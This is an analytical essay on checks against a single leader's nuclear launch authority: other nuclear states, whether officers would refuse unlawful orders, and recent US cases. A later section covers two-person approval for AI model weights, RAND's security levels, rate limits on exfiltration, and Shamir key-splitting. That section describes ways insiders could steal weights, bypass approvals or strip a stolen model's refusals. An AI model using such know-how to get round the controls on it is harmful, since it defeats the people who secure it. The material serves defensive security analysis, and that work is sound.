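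A lock could also block valid orders. If the war room failed to reach the second official one time in ten, as in the earlier example, a lock covering every launch would block 10% of valid orders. If warning officers held an alternative share and failed to confirm a real attack one time in 20, the lock would block 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of them. That assumes the two failures are independent, but a strike on the communications network might cause both. Under a law, the war room could send the order anyway and argue about it later. That discretion makes a law weaker than a lock against a determined president but safer in a surprise attack.

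This suggests using a law for a broad rule and a lock only for a narrow one. A lock that could block retaliation would be hard to justify even at a 0.5% risk. For a first strike with hours to spare, the war room could almost certainly find one of three officials, so a lock would do little harm. A president might still order the military to reassemble the codes, but that would take time and involve many people, and Congress could forbid it in advance.

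### What other nuclear states do

American reformers sometimes point to countries where more than one person seems to make the launch decision. Almost every nuclear state claims to have a two-person rule, but Lewis and Tertrais found that the phrase can mean several things. It can mean that two people must physically act together, that an official must authenticate or verify an order but has no clear right to refuse it, or that launchers and warheads have separate chains of command. The evidence from six countries about the top of the chain is as follows.

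| Country | On the public record | Reported or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Under the 2014 military doctrine, the president decides | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help prepare the order, and their part may be indispensable |
| Britain | Only the prime minister can authorise use | Two Cabinet Office staff, one military and one civilian, authenticate the order |
| France | The president heads the armed forces and gives the order | The head of his personal military office enters a code of his own |
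| India | The Political Council authorises use, and the final decision rests with the prime minister | The national security adviser may have to pass on the order |
| Pakistan | A command authority of civilian ministers and military chiefs controls the weapons, with the prime minister in the chair | Members seek consensus and otherwise take a majority vote, and three people share the enabling code |
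| China | The Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces | Xi Jinping probably decides alone, and missiles and warheads may need separate orders |

Russia may come closest to dividing the codes among its top leaders. By Blair's account, until 1991 the Soviet president and defence minister each had to send a separate code, which the chief of the General Staff combined with one of his own. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether this still holds. Valery Yarynich, who wrote a standard work on Russian command and control, said that the three leaders prepare the authorisation together, but this does not settle whether the other two could refuse the president.

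Even under the Soviet arrangement, a launch would not always have physically required the political leaders' consent. The General Staff held the launch codes, and the leaders' briefcases were communication devices that were neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. In Blair's summary, the president and minister had the right to use the weapons, while the General Staff and the commanders had the ability.

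Britain shows that reports of a second key can be wrong. The historian Peter Hennessy suggested that the chief of the defence staff had to provide his codes alongside the prime minister's. Former officials strongly dispute this, and Lewis and Tertrais conclude that it seems to be wrong. They also group Britain with countries where one person would not in practice decide alone, because cabinets there traditionally take decisions together, but their comparison table lists no collective deliberation for Britain. The tradition may lead a prime minister to call colleagues, but the published procedure does not require it.

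French law does not require the president to consult anyone. A separate security chain, usually staffed by a special unit of the gendarmerie, checks that an order is legitimate and that the forces carry out exactly what the president ordered. This resembles authentication in the American system more than a veto. Whether India requires a second consent depends on whether the national security adviser can block the prime minister's order or only relays it. Vipin Narang, a scholar of nuclear strategy, thinks the prime minister may be unable to release the weapons without the adviser, but India's 2017 military doctrine gives the final decision "solely" to the prime minister.

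Pakistan has the most explicit collective body. Its National Command Authority was created in 2000 and, under a 2010 law, has five senior civilians and four senior military officers as members. Much of what outsiders know about how it would decide comes from serving and retired Pakistani officials, who have reason to reassure foreign governments that nobody could misuse the weapons. Even if they are right, the decision may not be in civilian hands. Lewis and Tertrais suspect that the generals would in effect make it, though the arrangement may still protect the country from a rash prime minister. China's commission is collective on paper, but in 2019 Xi was its chairman and only civilian member. One analyst claims that China's missile and warhead units receive separate orders. If true, this would divide the ability to launch without requiring a second person's consent at the top.

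Wellerstein concluded in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* that in practically every nuclear state one person has the power to order a strike. Lewis and Tertrais are more inclined to see shared decisions in Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel. The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give custom, since the published rules usually name one leader or a body that he chairs.

The comparison does help reformers on deterrence. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries think a country less likely to retaliate because its leaders are supposed to decide together. They suggest that every nuclear state might adopt a deliberative process like the one India and Pakistan claim to have. Neither country's experience tests a second consent under American conditions, however. Pakistan's strategic forces do not hold the warheads in peacetime, and India long kept its warheads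 in civilian custody until the order came, so neither has depended on launching hundreds of missiles from silos within minutes. An American president considering a first strike would not usually need to launch that quickly either.

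## Whether officers would refuse an order

The case for requiring a second person's consent is much weaker if senior officers would refuse a reckless order anyway. Defenders of sole authority expect officers to refuse, or at least to ask enough questions to stop the strike. Reformers think it is unwise to count on this. As far as the public knows, no American president has ordered a nuclear strike that his officers thought unlawful, so both sides argue from military law, a few episodes in which officials prepared for a bad order, and what former commanders say they would have done.

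### The duty to refuse

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, requires service members to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. According to Knight-Boyle, the penalties for disobeying a lawful order are dishonourable discharge, loss of pay and up to five years' confinement in peacetime, and up to death in wartime. An officer who is unsure whether an order is lawful therefore risks committing a crime either by obeying or by refusing.

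The test for whether a soldier must obey an order is associated with the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders, and a court martial convicted him of murder. Shulkitas (2026) explains in *The Discipline of Refusal* that this defence fails if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the order was unlawful. Lawyers call such an order manifestly unlawful. The examples officers learn include firing on noncombatants, giving no quarter to enemies who surrender, and deliberately cutting off civilians' food or water.

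The test for refusing an order is stricter than the test for obeying one. The Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, lets a court infer that an order was lawful unless it was patently illegal, and a subordinate disobeys at his own risk. A military judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful. Feaver, the political scientist who testified to the Senate in 2017, likewise described a presumption that orders arriving through the chain of command are legal.

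| The order | An officer who obeys | An officer who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Manifestly unlawful | Can be convicted for carrying it out | Has done his duty |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Is probably safe if he did not know | Is safe only if a judge later agrees with him |
| Lawful but reckless | Commits no offence | Can be convicted of disobedience |

An officer who wants to avoid prison should therefore obey unless the order is plainly illegal. Someone who expected his refusal to prevent a nuclear war might not care much about a court martial, but the same rules have shaped his training and habits for decades. When Wellerstein and his colleagues asked Perry, the former defense secretary, whether the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could disobey a launch order, Perry thought a chairman might try but would face legal consequences such as a court martial.

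Many people who write about the military do not want officers to refuse an order that is lawful but reckless. Shulkitas argues that refusing lawful orders would place military judgement above the elected government. He proposes that an officer with a serious constitutional concern put it in writing to his commander and copy it to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct, while the decision stays with whoever has the authority to make it. This might work for a troop deployment that lasts for months, but a launch order takes minutes, so the letter would arrive too late to stop the launch. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, leave the checking of contentious policies to elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public. Under sole authority, however, the president can order a launch without asking any of them.

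### Judging a nuclear target

The United States holds that nuclear weapons are not inherently unlawful and that the ordinary law of armed conflict governs their use. An officer would have to apply the principles of necessity, distinction and proportionality, which Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, described to the Senate. An order to destroy a city only to kill its inhabitants would violate distinction as plainly as an order to shoot villagers.

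A president who wanted a strike would rarely have to give a plainly illegal order. Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, gave Knight-Boyle the example of an option that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He considered this proportionate, provided that someone could show a lawyer that the strike would save them. But the number of lives saved depends on what Russia would have done otherwise. By expected deaths alone, a cruder measure than the legal test, a 10% chance that Russia was about to attack would mean 17 million lives saved, more than twice the number killed. At 4%, the strike would save 6.8 million, fewer than it killed. An officer with a few minutes to decide could not tell whether the chance was 10% or 4%.

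It may also be unclear whether an order to retaliate is lawful. Some lawyers argue that a country may respond to an enemy's violation with an otherwise unlawful act, called a reprisal, to make the enemy stop. Brad Clark, a former Army lawyer and Pentagon nuclear policy official quoted by Knight-Boyle, said that whether a reprisal is lawful "may be in the eye of the beholder". No court would rule before the launch. Pentagon and Strategic Command lawyers would almost certainly give an opinion, but officers who are not lawyers would decide whether to comply.

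Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have started by asking whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were involved. The wording of both questions comes from American nuclear policy, which the president sets. A president who said that Iran's nuclear programme threatened a vital interest would have answered them, at least formally, and left the commander to argue about civilian casualties.

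### Why prepared options are harder to refuse

Lawyers review the strike options in the president's book before he sees them. The review makes it less likely that he will choose an unlawful strike, but it also makes an order harder to refuse. An officer who objects has to argue that the lawyers were wrong or that circumstances have changed, while the president can reply that the military put the option in the book.

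Circumstances matter because proportionality compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage at the time. A planned strike on a Russian missile field might be lawful in the middle of a nuclear war and unlawful in peacetime. The advance review can establish what the weapons would hit and roughly how many people they would kill, but whoever takes the president's call has to judge whether there is a good enough reason to use them at that moment.

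Very few people could refuse an order on legal grounds. The crews who receive it do not know why the president gave it or whether an attack is under way, so refusal depends on the officers in the command centre and probably the head of Strategic Command. Kehler, who would have asked the president for more information, told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine these officers saying "You got it, boss" to an illegal order. He said this was theoretically possible but that he found it implausible.

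The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order rather than a refusal. That fits General Hyten's 2017 remark that the military would offer the president lawful alternatives. A president who wants a nuclear strike on a particular country might therefore still get one, with a smaller warhead or a different target.

Wellerstein believes that officers would somehow avoid carrying out an obviously mad order to destroy everyone. He worries about ill-advised or impulsive orders that look less apocalyptic, and doubts that officers would stop one that was properly authenticated. He does not consider disobedience "a real 'check'", because relying on it means hoping that the system will fail to work as designed at the right moment.

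### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base to be a Minuteman launch officer. He asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a president who had considered it, was sane and was acting legally. He was not satisfied with the answers and kept asking. The Air Force took him off missile duty and then discharged him.

The evidence for Hering's story is good. He kept a journal at the time, a magazine article about him entered the record of the 1976 House hearings, and Wellerstein interviewed him with *Radiolab* four decades later. Most of this evidence comes from Hering's side, and he wrote in his journal that the official statement disqualifying him could not have been more false. But nobody disputes that he asked the question and lost his career.

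Hering never refused an order. The Air Force removed him because he wanted to understand an order before promising to carry it out, long before he could have received a real one. The officers who remain accept that someone else decides whether an order is justified. This selection also affects the senior ranks, since some of the generals who would have to question a president began as launch officers, as Kehler did. It would not make them reckless, but a force that removes doubters at the start of their careers seems unlikely to produce many refusals.

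### Schlesinger and Milley

In 1974, during the last months of Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was alarmed by Nixon's erratic behaviour and reportedly told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave a nuclear launch order. Knight-Boyle cites Schlesinger's 2014 New York Times obituary for this, but no written instruction. The story may well be true, but the exact wording matters, because asking to be told about an order is a much smaller demand than requiring officers to wait for approval.

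Even in the stronger version, the officers would not have been obliged to follow Schlesinger's instruction. According to Perry, the secretary is outside the nuclear chain of command, so a duty officer with a valid order from Nixon and a contrary instruction from Schlesinger would have had to choose between them. Nixon never gave the order. The episode is evidence that a cabinet member was prepared to obstruct a launch order and did not trust the existing procedure to stop one.

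General Mark Milley's actions are better documented. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs, he called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, to say that the United States was not planning to attack. He also met senior officers on 8 January to go over the launch procedure. Knight-Boyle writes that he advised those involved to call him if the president gave a nuclear order.

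Milley told Congress in September 2021 that his calls were meant to reassure a nervous Chinese military, that civilian officials knew about them, and that the meeting was a review of existing procedure. He denied trying to put himself in the chain of command. His testimony and his memorandum to Congress are stronger evidence than an obituary because they are firsthand and came within a year of the events. But he had a strong reason to call the meeting routine, since critics were accusing him of usurping the president's authority.

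The two accounts are compatible. Under the ordinary procedure the chairman joins the conference with the president, so Milley added no step by asking officers to make sure he was included. Joining would have given him a chance to argue with Trump. If Trump had listened and repeated the order, Milley would have had no authority to stop it, and nobody knows whether he would have tried.

### The submarine B-59

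The best-known story of an officer preventing a nuclear launch comes from the Soviet navy. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew had been out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. By Orlov's account, the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, calmed the captain, and the submarine surfaced.

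Arkhipov said the danger came after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. By his account, the captain took this for an attack and ordered the crew to dive and prepare to fire, until Arkhipov recognised that the Americans were signalling. Both men gave their accounts decades later. They agree that Arkhipov restrained the captain but disagree about when and why, and it is uncertain how close the crew came to firing.

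Popular accounts say that three officers had to consent to using the torpedo, and that Arkhipov was the one who refused. On another boat, these accounts say, only the captain and the political officer would have had to agree, but Arkhipov's presence added a third. It is unclear whether this was a written rule or reflected his standing in the brigade. Other veterans of the mission have said that firing a nuclear torpedo required permission from Moscow in any case.

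The B-59 incident is better evidence for the two-person rule than for relying on a general to refuse a president. Arkhipov was near the captain, knew what the captain knew and could see the state he was in. The captain he restrained also had no order from above. An American commander would be hearing the order from his own commander-in-chief by telephone. The order would be presumed lawful, and the strike would not need his consent.

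### Dismissals and the lawmakers' video

Since 2025 the Trump administration has removed many of the people who might have to object to an order. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. That same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the senior military lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to the president's orders. By October 2026 War on the Rocks described the pace at which senior civilian and uniformed leaders were being removed as unprecedented.

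*Surprise shake-up* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, describes the latest known case. According to unnamed defence officials quoted in The Atlantic, the Pentagon removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, head of strategy, plans and policy on the Joint Staff, in the last week of October, while Trump was thought to be considering new strikes on Iran. Nobody gave a reason. AFP also reports that Hegseth said in September that he had cut the number of generals and admirals by 20%, though War on the Rocks describes the cut as planned. Hegseth said the aim was "accountability" and suggested that the cuts fell on officers who had not supported his changes.

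These dismissals weaken the case for relying on refusal, even though none is known to involve a nuclear order. A commander considering an objection knows that other officers were recently dismissed, and the lawyers he consults may know why their predecessors left. However, an officer who was slow to support Hegseth's personnel policies would not necessarily have refused an unlawful strike, and the new commanders may take the law as seriously as the old ones did.

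In November 2025 six members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies released a video urging service members to refuse illegal orders and telling them, "Know that we have your back." They did not say which orders they meant. Trump accused them of sedition, and the Pentagon opened an investigation into one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain who is still subject to military law.

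The video stated the law accurately, so the dispute was about whether politicians should be giving such advice and how troops would interpret it. Critics could fairly say that a general appeal leaves a young soldier to guess which orders are illegal. But the government's response showed that repeating the rule in public could itself bring official trouble. It also left the six isolated. Zlotow (2026), an anti-war campaigner, complains in the polemic *Time for all US service personnel in Middle East to disobey illegal Trump orders* that no other members of Congress joined them. Officers who refused an order would need more political protection than the six had.

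### Trump's statements on Iran

The question of refusal became more pressing when the United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026. On 7 April Trump threatened Iran's whole civilisation, then agreed to a ceasefire within hours. Vice President JD Vance had warned of weapons not yet used in the war, but the White House denied that he meant nuclear ones, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Trump rules out striking Iran with nuclear weapon*. Davenport of the Arms Control Association writes in *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* (2026) that the April threat raised concern that Trump was considering a nuclear strike.

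The June threat and the September threats below come from a statement by more than 200 campaign groups, quoted in Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*. The August denial appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*.

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said |
|---|---|
| 7 April | "A whole civilization will die tonight" |
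| 23 April | "No, I wouldn't use it", of a nuclear weapon |
| 8 June | "We have the ultimate alternative, hopefully never to be used again" |
| About 31 August | "What a stupid question", when asked about using a nuclear weapon |
| 20 September | "If and when do I blow the entire nation up?" |
| 23 September | "Do I annihilate the Islamic Republic, and do it quickly?" |
| 15 October | "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to." |

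*Trump rules out using a nuclear bomb on Iran* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post, called Trump's October remark his first explicit denial, but he had said much the same in April. None of the threats mentions nuclear weapons by name, though the one in June comes close. Trump said no each time a reporter asked him directly whether he would use them.

A public denial does not bind the president, and the campaign groups pointed out that he often changes policy abruptly. But if a nuclear order for Iran arrived, the denial would give a duty officer an obvious reason to ask what had changed since he ruled it out. The president's threats might also help an officer refuse, because carrying out the threat of 7 April literally would mean attacking a civilian population, which is manifestly unlawful.

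A limited strike would be harder to refuse. Trump told the website Newsmax in October that he might attack Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran is believed to have a nuclear facility under granite, though he was talking about conventional bombs. If he instead ordered a strike there with a single low-yield nuclear weapon, it would have a military target and a stated reason, and it would take place during an existing war. A commander would have to argue that the strike was unnecessary or that the estimated fallout was too great.

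Andreasen and Lake, the former Clinton officials, acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times that an officer might refuse an unlawful order, but they doubted that this was a viable check on a president willing to fire and replace anyone who stood in his way.

### The claim about General Caine

In April 2026 Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, made an unconfirmed claim on a podcast that Trump had tried to use the nuclear codes at an emergency White House meeting and that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had stopped him. If true, it would be the first known refusal. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found no credible report of such an incident, and Johnson later wrote that there was no confirmation. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that a White House spokesperson told Newsweek the claim was false.

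Johnson offered no evidence for his story, and it fits the launch procedure badly. The president's codes are on a card that he or his aide carries, and Caine, as chairman, has no authority to withhold them. Caine could have argued with the president, but that is not what Johnson described. The fact-checking site Snopes, quoted in AlterNet's *Insider claims Trump demanded 'nuclear codes' in April in refuted claim*, also found no such meeting on the White House's public calendar and noted that Caine had publicly supported the war. These objections are weaker, because a secret emergency meeting probably wouldn't appear on the calendar and a general can support a war while opposing a nuclear strike in it.

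The claim should not count as evidence that generals will refuse, but it shows why a real refusal might be hard to confirm. Outsiders would probably hear a secondhand rumour and then an official denial, as they do when nothing has happened.

### What would count as evidence

The most useful evidence would come from exercises. Strategic Command could give its officers, without warning, a simulated order that was properly authenticated but unlawful, and record how many asked questions, how many refused and how long each took. The defenders would have a much stronger case if most officers refused a prepared option when the scenario gave no reason for it, and the reformers would if most asked one question and then transmitted the order. The same test with a plausible wartime reason would probably matter more, because Weaver and Knight-Boyle both regard an erratic president in a war as the greater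 danger. The military might have such results, but it has published none.

Written rules would also be useful evidence. An instruction on what the war room should do when the commander of Strategic Command objects, or a rule protecting an officer who pauses an order for legal review, would show that the system is meant to accommodate refusal. A rule requiring the duty officer to transmit any authenticated order at once would suggest the opposite. So would a pattern of dismissing officers who were willing to raise legal objections and promoting those who were not.

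Statements by retired commanders are weaker evidence. Kehler and Weaver know the system far better than their critics, so their confidence deserves some weight, but they are predicting what they or their successors would do in a situation none of them has faced. The officers most likely to hesitate may also have left the nuclear force years earlier, as Hering did. The lack of any known refusal proves little, since no unlawful order is known to have been given.

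### Why a refusal may only delay the order

The president cannot transmit a launch message himself, so there would be no launch if everyone who holds the codes refused to send it. But he needs only one of them to agree. The war room has several shifts of officers, other command centres can send the message, and the president can relieve a commander and give the order to a deputy. This sequence could be over quickly, although McKeon, the former Pentagon official, described it to the Senate as a constitutional crisis.

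Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each officer who could send a particular reckless order has a 70% chance of refusing it. If the president can try four of them in turn, all four refuse only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and the strike goes ahead in the other 76% of cases. If the law instead required one particular officer's consent, the strike would go ahead 30% of the time. If all four had to consent, it would go ahead less than 1% of the time. The results differ because the president can go around officers who refuse in the first case but not in the others.

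The calculation treats the four decisions as independent, which they would not be. An officer who learned that two colleagues had refused might find it easier to refuse. But the president would choose whom to try next, and would look for someone more willing.

A president whose order is refused can turn to the next official in line, as Nixon did in October 1973. He ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor, who was investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. The refusals still mattered, because they caused a public outcry that forced the administration to appoint a new prosecutor within two weeks, but no such remedy exists once a missile has been launched.

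Even so, a delay of a few hours could save a great many lives. A drunk or furious president might sober up or calm down, an intelligence report might turn out to be wrong, or the vice president and cabinet might have time to act under the 25th Amendment. Delay would help much less if the president was calm, had a war to justify the strike and still wanted it hours later.

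## Two-person approval inside AI companies

A president who orders a launch still needs someone in the war room to send the message, but an engineer at an AI company may be able to copy its best model alone if his account has permission to read the files. Multi-party authorisation, the computer-security form of the two-person rule, removes that permission and grants an employee access only when another approves the request.

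### What a thief or a rogue employee could take

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 security and AI experts about protecting weights, explains that they are worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the network that the weights fit into, but an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

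A thief who copies a model's weights once can make as many more copies as he likes, while someone who steals a warhead has only one weapon. The warhead's owner can also discover the loss by counting what is left, but an AI company may not notice the theft because the original model is still there. The lock on an American bomb stays with the bomb if it is stolen, but many of an AI company's safeguards remain on its own servers. These include monitoring of what users ask and classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous answers. A stolen model would still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but further training would probably remove this safeguard easily, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

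RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

An employee could also do harm without copying any weights. One who can change the training code can alter the next model, and one who can change the deployment settings can switch off a safeguard for a chosen customer. Anthropic already exempts some customers from certain classifiers after checking that they are legitimate and reasonably secure and have obeyed its rules. A full two-person rule would also require a second employee to approve each exemption.

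Companies may also run versions of their models internally with weaker safeguards than the public versions have. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced models will first exist inside the companies that build them, where some staff have privileged access. They recommend written rules on who may use these models and for what, with stricter rules for more sensitive access. They acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models internally, so nobody can tell from public evidence how common such versions are.

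### Requesting access, step by step

Anthropic set out its version of the rule in *Frontier Model Security*, published in July 2023. It compared two-party control to the two keys of a secure vault and wrote that large technology companies already used it against sophisticated attackers and insiders. It argued that even a small AI company could afford two-party control. Anthropic was still putting the rule into practice at the time, but its 2025 report describes a working system.

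Suppose an engineer has to move a model's weights to a new data centre. Nobody has standing access to the weights, so on an ordinary day his account cannot open them, and a hacker who steals his password does not get them.

To get access, the engineer proves his identity with a physical security key, which a hacker can't copy by tricking him into typing a password. He also writes down why he needs the weights. Another person must then approve the request when he makes it, so he can't reuse an approval from an earlier job. His access ends automatically after a limited period.

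The last step is logging. RAND recommends that companies record every sensitive interaction in a system that accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit old ones. Otherwise an employee who misused his access could delete the evidence, and the colleague who approved the request could deny having done so. Anthropic collects security events centrally and uses software to look for unusual activity, but its report does not describe how it protects the log from its own administrators.

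An approver at an AI company judges a written reason and may never see what the engineer does with the access, whereas the second person in a missile control centre is present while the task is done. A dishonest engineer with a plausible reason would probably get approval. Someone who approves several requests a day might also stop reading them closely, as the teams at Minot stopped checking the missiles they handled. The time limit reduces the damage and the log helps investigators afterwards, but neither allows a second person to stop a wrong act while it is happening.

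The approver's independence also matters. Anthropic's 2025 report refers only to "a second party" and does not specify whether that person must come from another team or may report to the requester. An approver who depends on the requester for promotion is a weaker check than a security officer in a different department.

### What Anthropic promised, and who has checked

In 2023 Anthropic wanted two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. The measures it described in 2025 are narrower. A second person must approve access to model weights, and some changes to the code that handles weights and security need extra reviews. Programmers must also sign each change cryptographically, which makes it hard to submit one in a colleague's name.

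Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files and for minor updates to changes that someone has already approved. This lets people focus on the risky changes. But if the same model helps write a change and then reviews it, it might miss the same mistake twice.

These measures are part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 standard, which the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. The standard was meant to make model weights highly protected against theft by most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as employees without any access to the systems that process weights. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who include anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

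Anthropic therefore did not claim to be secure against the employees who use the approval system. Two-party control probably still makes theft harder for them, since each needs a colleague's approval. When Anthropic announced the new protections, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It has since rewritten the safety policy that contained these definitions, so they show only what it promised in 2025.

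Outsiders have checked some of this. Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Outside auditors also examined the early design of the Level 3 controls and suggested important improvements, and Anthropic hires specialists to attack its systems to find weaknesses. It published none of their findings on two-party control. A general certificate gives some assurance that a company follows its own procedures, but it doesn't show how often employees bypass the second approval. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as work still to do.

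The public knows even less about how the industry as a whole compares. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, concludes that public knowledge of how companies develop and safeguard frontier models remains limited. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops. If so, approval rules on a company's servers would not protect those copies.

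### RAND's security levels

RAND proposed five security levels to give companies and governments common terms for discussing how to protect model weights. It started with 38 ways to steal them, ranging from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and asked its experts how feasible each would be for different attackers. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offered the levels as a guide, not a formal standard that a company could pass or fail.

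| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds on access, approval and records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant staff have access, and a log shows which account opened the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Physical security keys, a log nobody can edit, and weights kept only on servers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No lasting access, and approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code |
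| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Logs protected by hardware, and vetting of investors and others with influence |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone, and no system for recovering a lost key |

RAND first calls for two-person approval at level 3, the lowest of its security levels meant to stop insiders. RAND called insider threats one of the biggest risks to a system that has reached only level 2. Its level 3 should hold against disgruntled employees and calls for controls on staff who work with the weights. Anthropic's Level 3, despite the similar name, did not cover insiders who could request access.

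At level 3, RAND also recommends that several people approve every full copy of the weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. It suggests letting at most 20 people make such copies, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own programs on the weights, with limits on what they can take out. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

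Limiting access to a model's weights reduces the number of people who could steal them, but it also leaves fewer colleagues available to approve a request at night. RAND proposes letting most researchers work with a model without being able to read its weights. They could ask it questions or train it further through a narrow interface. That interface needs careful design, because even a program that returned only one weight at a time could be run repeatedly until someone had them all.

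Another defence is to limit how fast data can leave. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than 80 years to take out a one-terabyte model, and all 50 together would need 20 months. But RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model may be a tenth of its full size or less, since a thief could store each weight less precisely or take only some of them. Fifty accounts could remove that much in two months. They would also far exceed another of RAND's example limits, 1% of the weights a year, so a company with a one-terabyte model would need a smaller quota or fewer accounts to meet it.

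A rate limit, like the coded lock on a warhead, still works when the people with access agree to break the rules. If one engineer persuades another to approve a theft, the data still has to leave slowly, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic had preliminary limits of this kind in 2025 and hoped eventually to make them strict enough that a thief could hardly finish before being caught. The method depends on models being large, so it would stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

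RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from 2026, begins to set detailed requirements for AI data centres at that level, but it does not show that anyone can meet them.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels from weights to the techniques that make models better, and shows the limits of approval rules. A company can lock weights in a few places and count the copies. Its know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and a brief conversation may pass some of it on. A company can require a second person to approve opening a file, but it cannot practically do the same for every conversation.

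### Splitting a key between three people

The administrators of approval software may be able to act without anyone else's consent. RAND warned that a company must close off ways around the second approval, such as a command that forces a change through or direct access to the underlying files. For weights in storage, a company can also divide the key that decrypts them, so that no one person can open the file alone.

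The split launch code described earlier always required the president's share. A company would more likely want any two of three officers to be able to act, in case one is ill or has left. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979.

Suppose the secret key is the number 7. A computer picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the two to define a straight line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x

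The secret is the height of the line where x is 0. The three officers receive its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a straight line, so any two officers can work back to the height at 0:

- The first and second calculate 2×10 − 13 = 7.
- The first and third calculate (3×10 − 16) ÷ 2 = 7.
- The second and third calculate 3×13 − 2×16 = 7.

One officer alone has a single point, and countless lines pass through it. But if the scheme uses ordinary whole numbers, his share reveals something about the secret. The second officer knows that 13 is the secret plus twice the random number. Twice any whole number is even, so the secret must be odd, which rules out half the possibilities.

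Real schemes avoid this by using finite-field arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime is 11, the shares become 10, 2 and 5. The first two officers calculate 2×10 − 2 = 18, which wraps round to 7. The second officer now learns nothing from his share, 2, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that share with exactly one random number, and the computer was equally likely to pick any of those numbers. An actual key is a far larger number, but the method is the same. To require three officers, the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

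Splitting a key into shares mathematically enforces k-of-n consent. A hacker who breaks into one officer's computer gets a share that is useless by itself, and no administrator can override the rule without a complete key. The system Anthropic described in 2025 relies on approvals instead, so an administrator who found a bypass could defeat it.

Key-splitting has its own limits. The computer that creates the shares holds the whole key and has to erase it. If two officers lose their shares, nobody can open the file again. RAND's level 5 prohibits systems for retrieving a lost key, and a strict reader might count a spare share as one.

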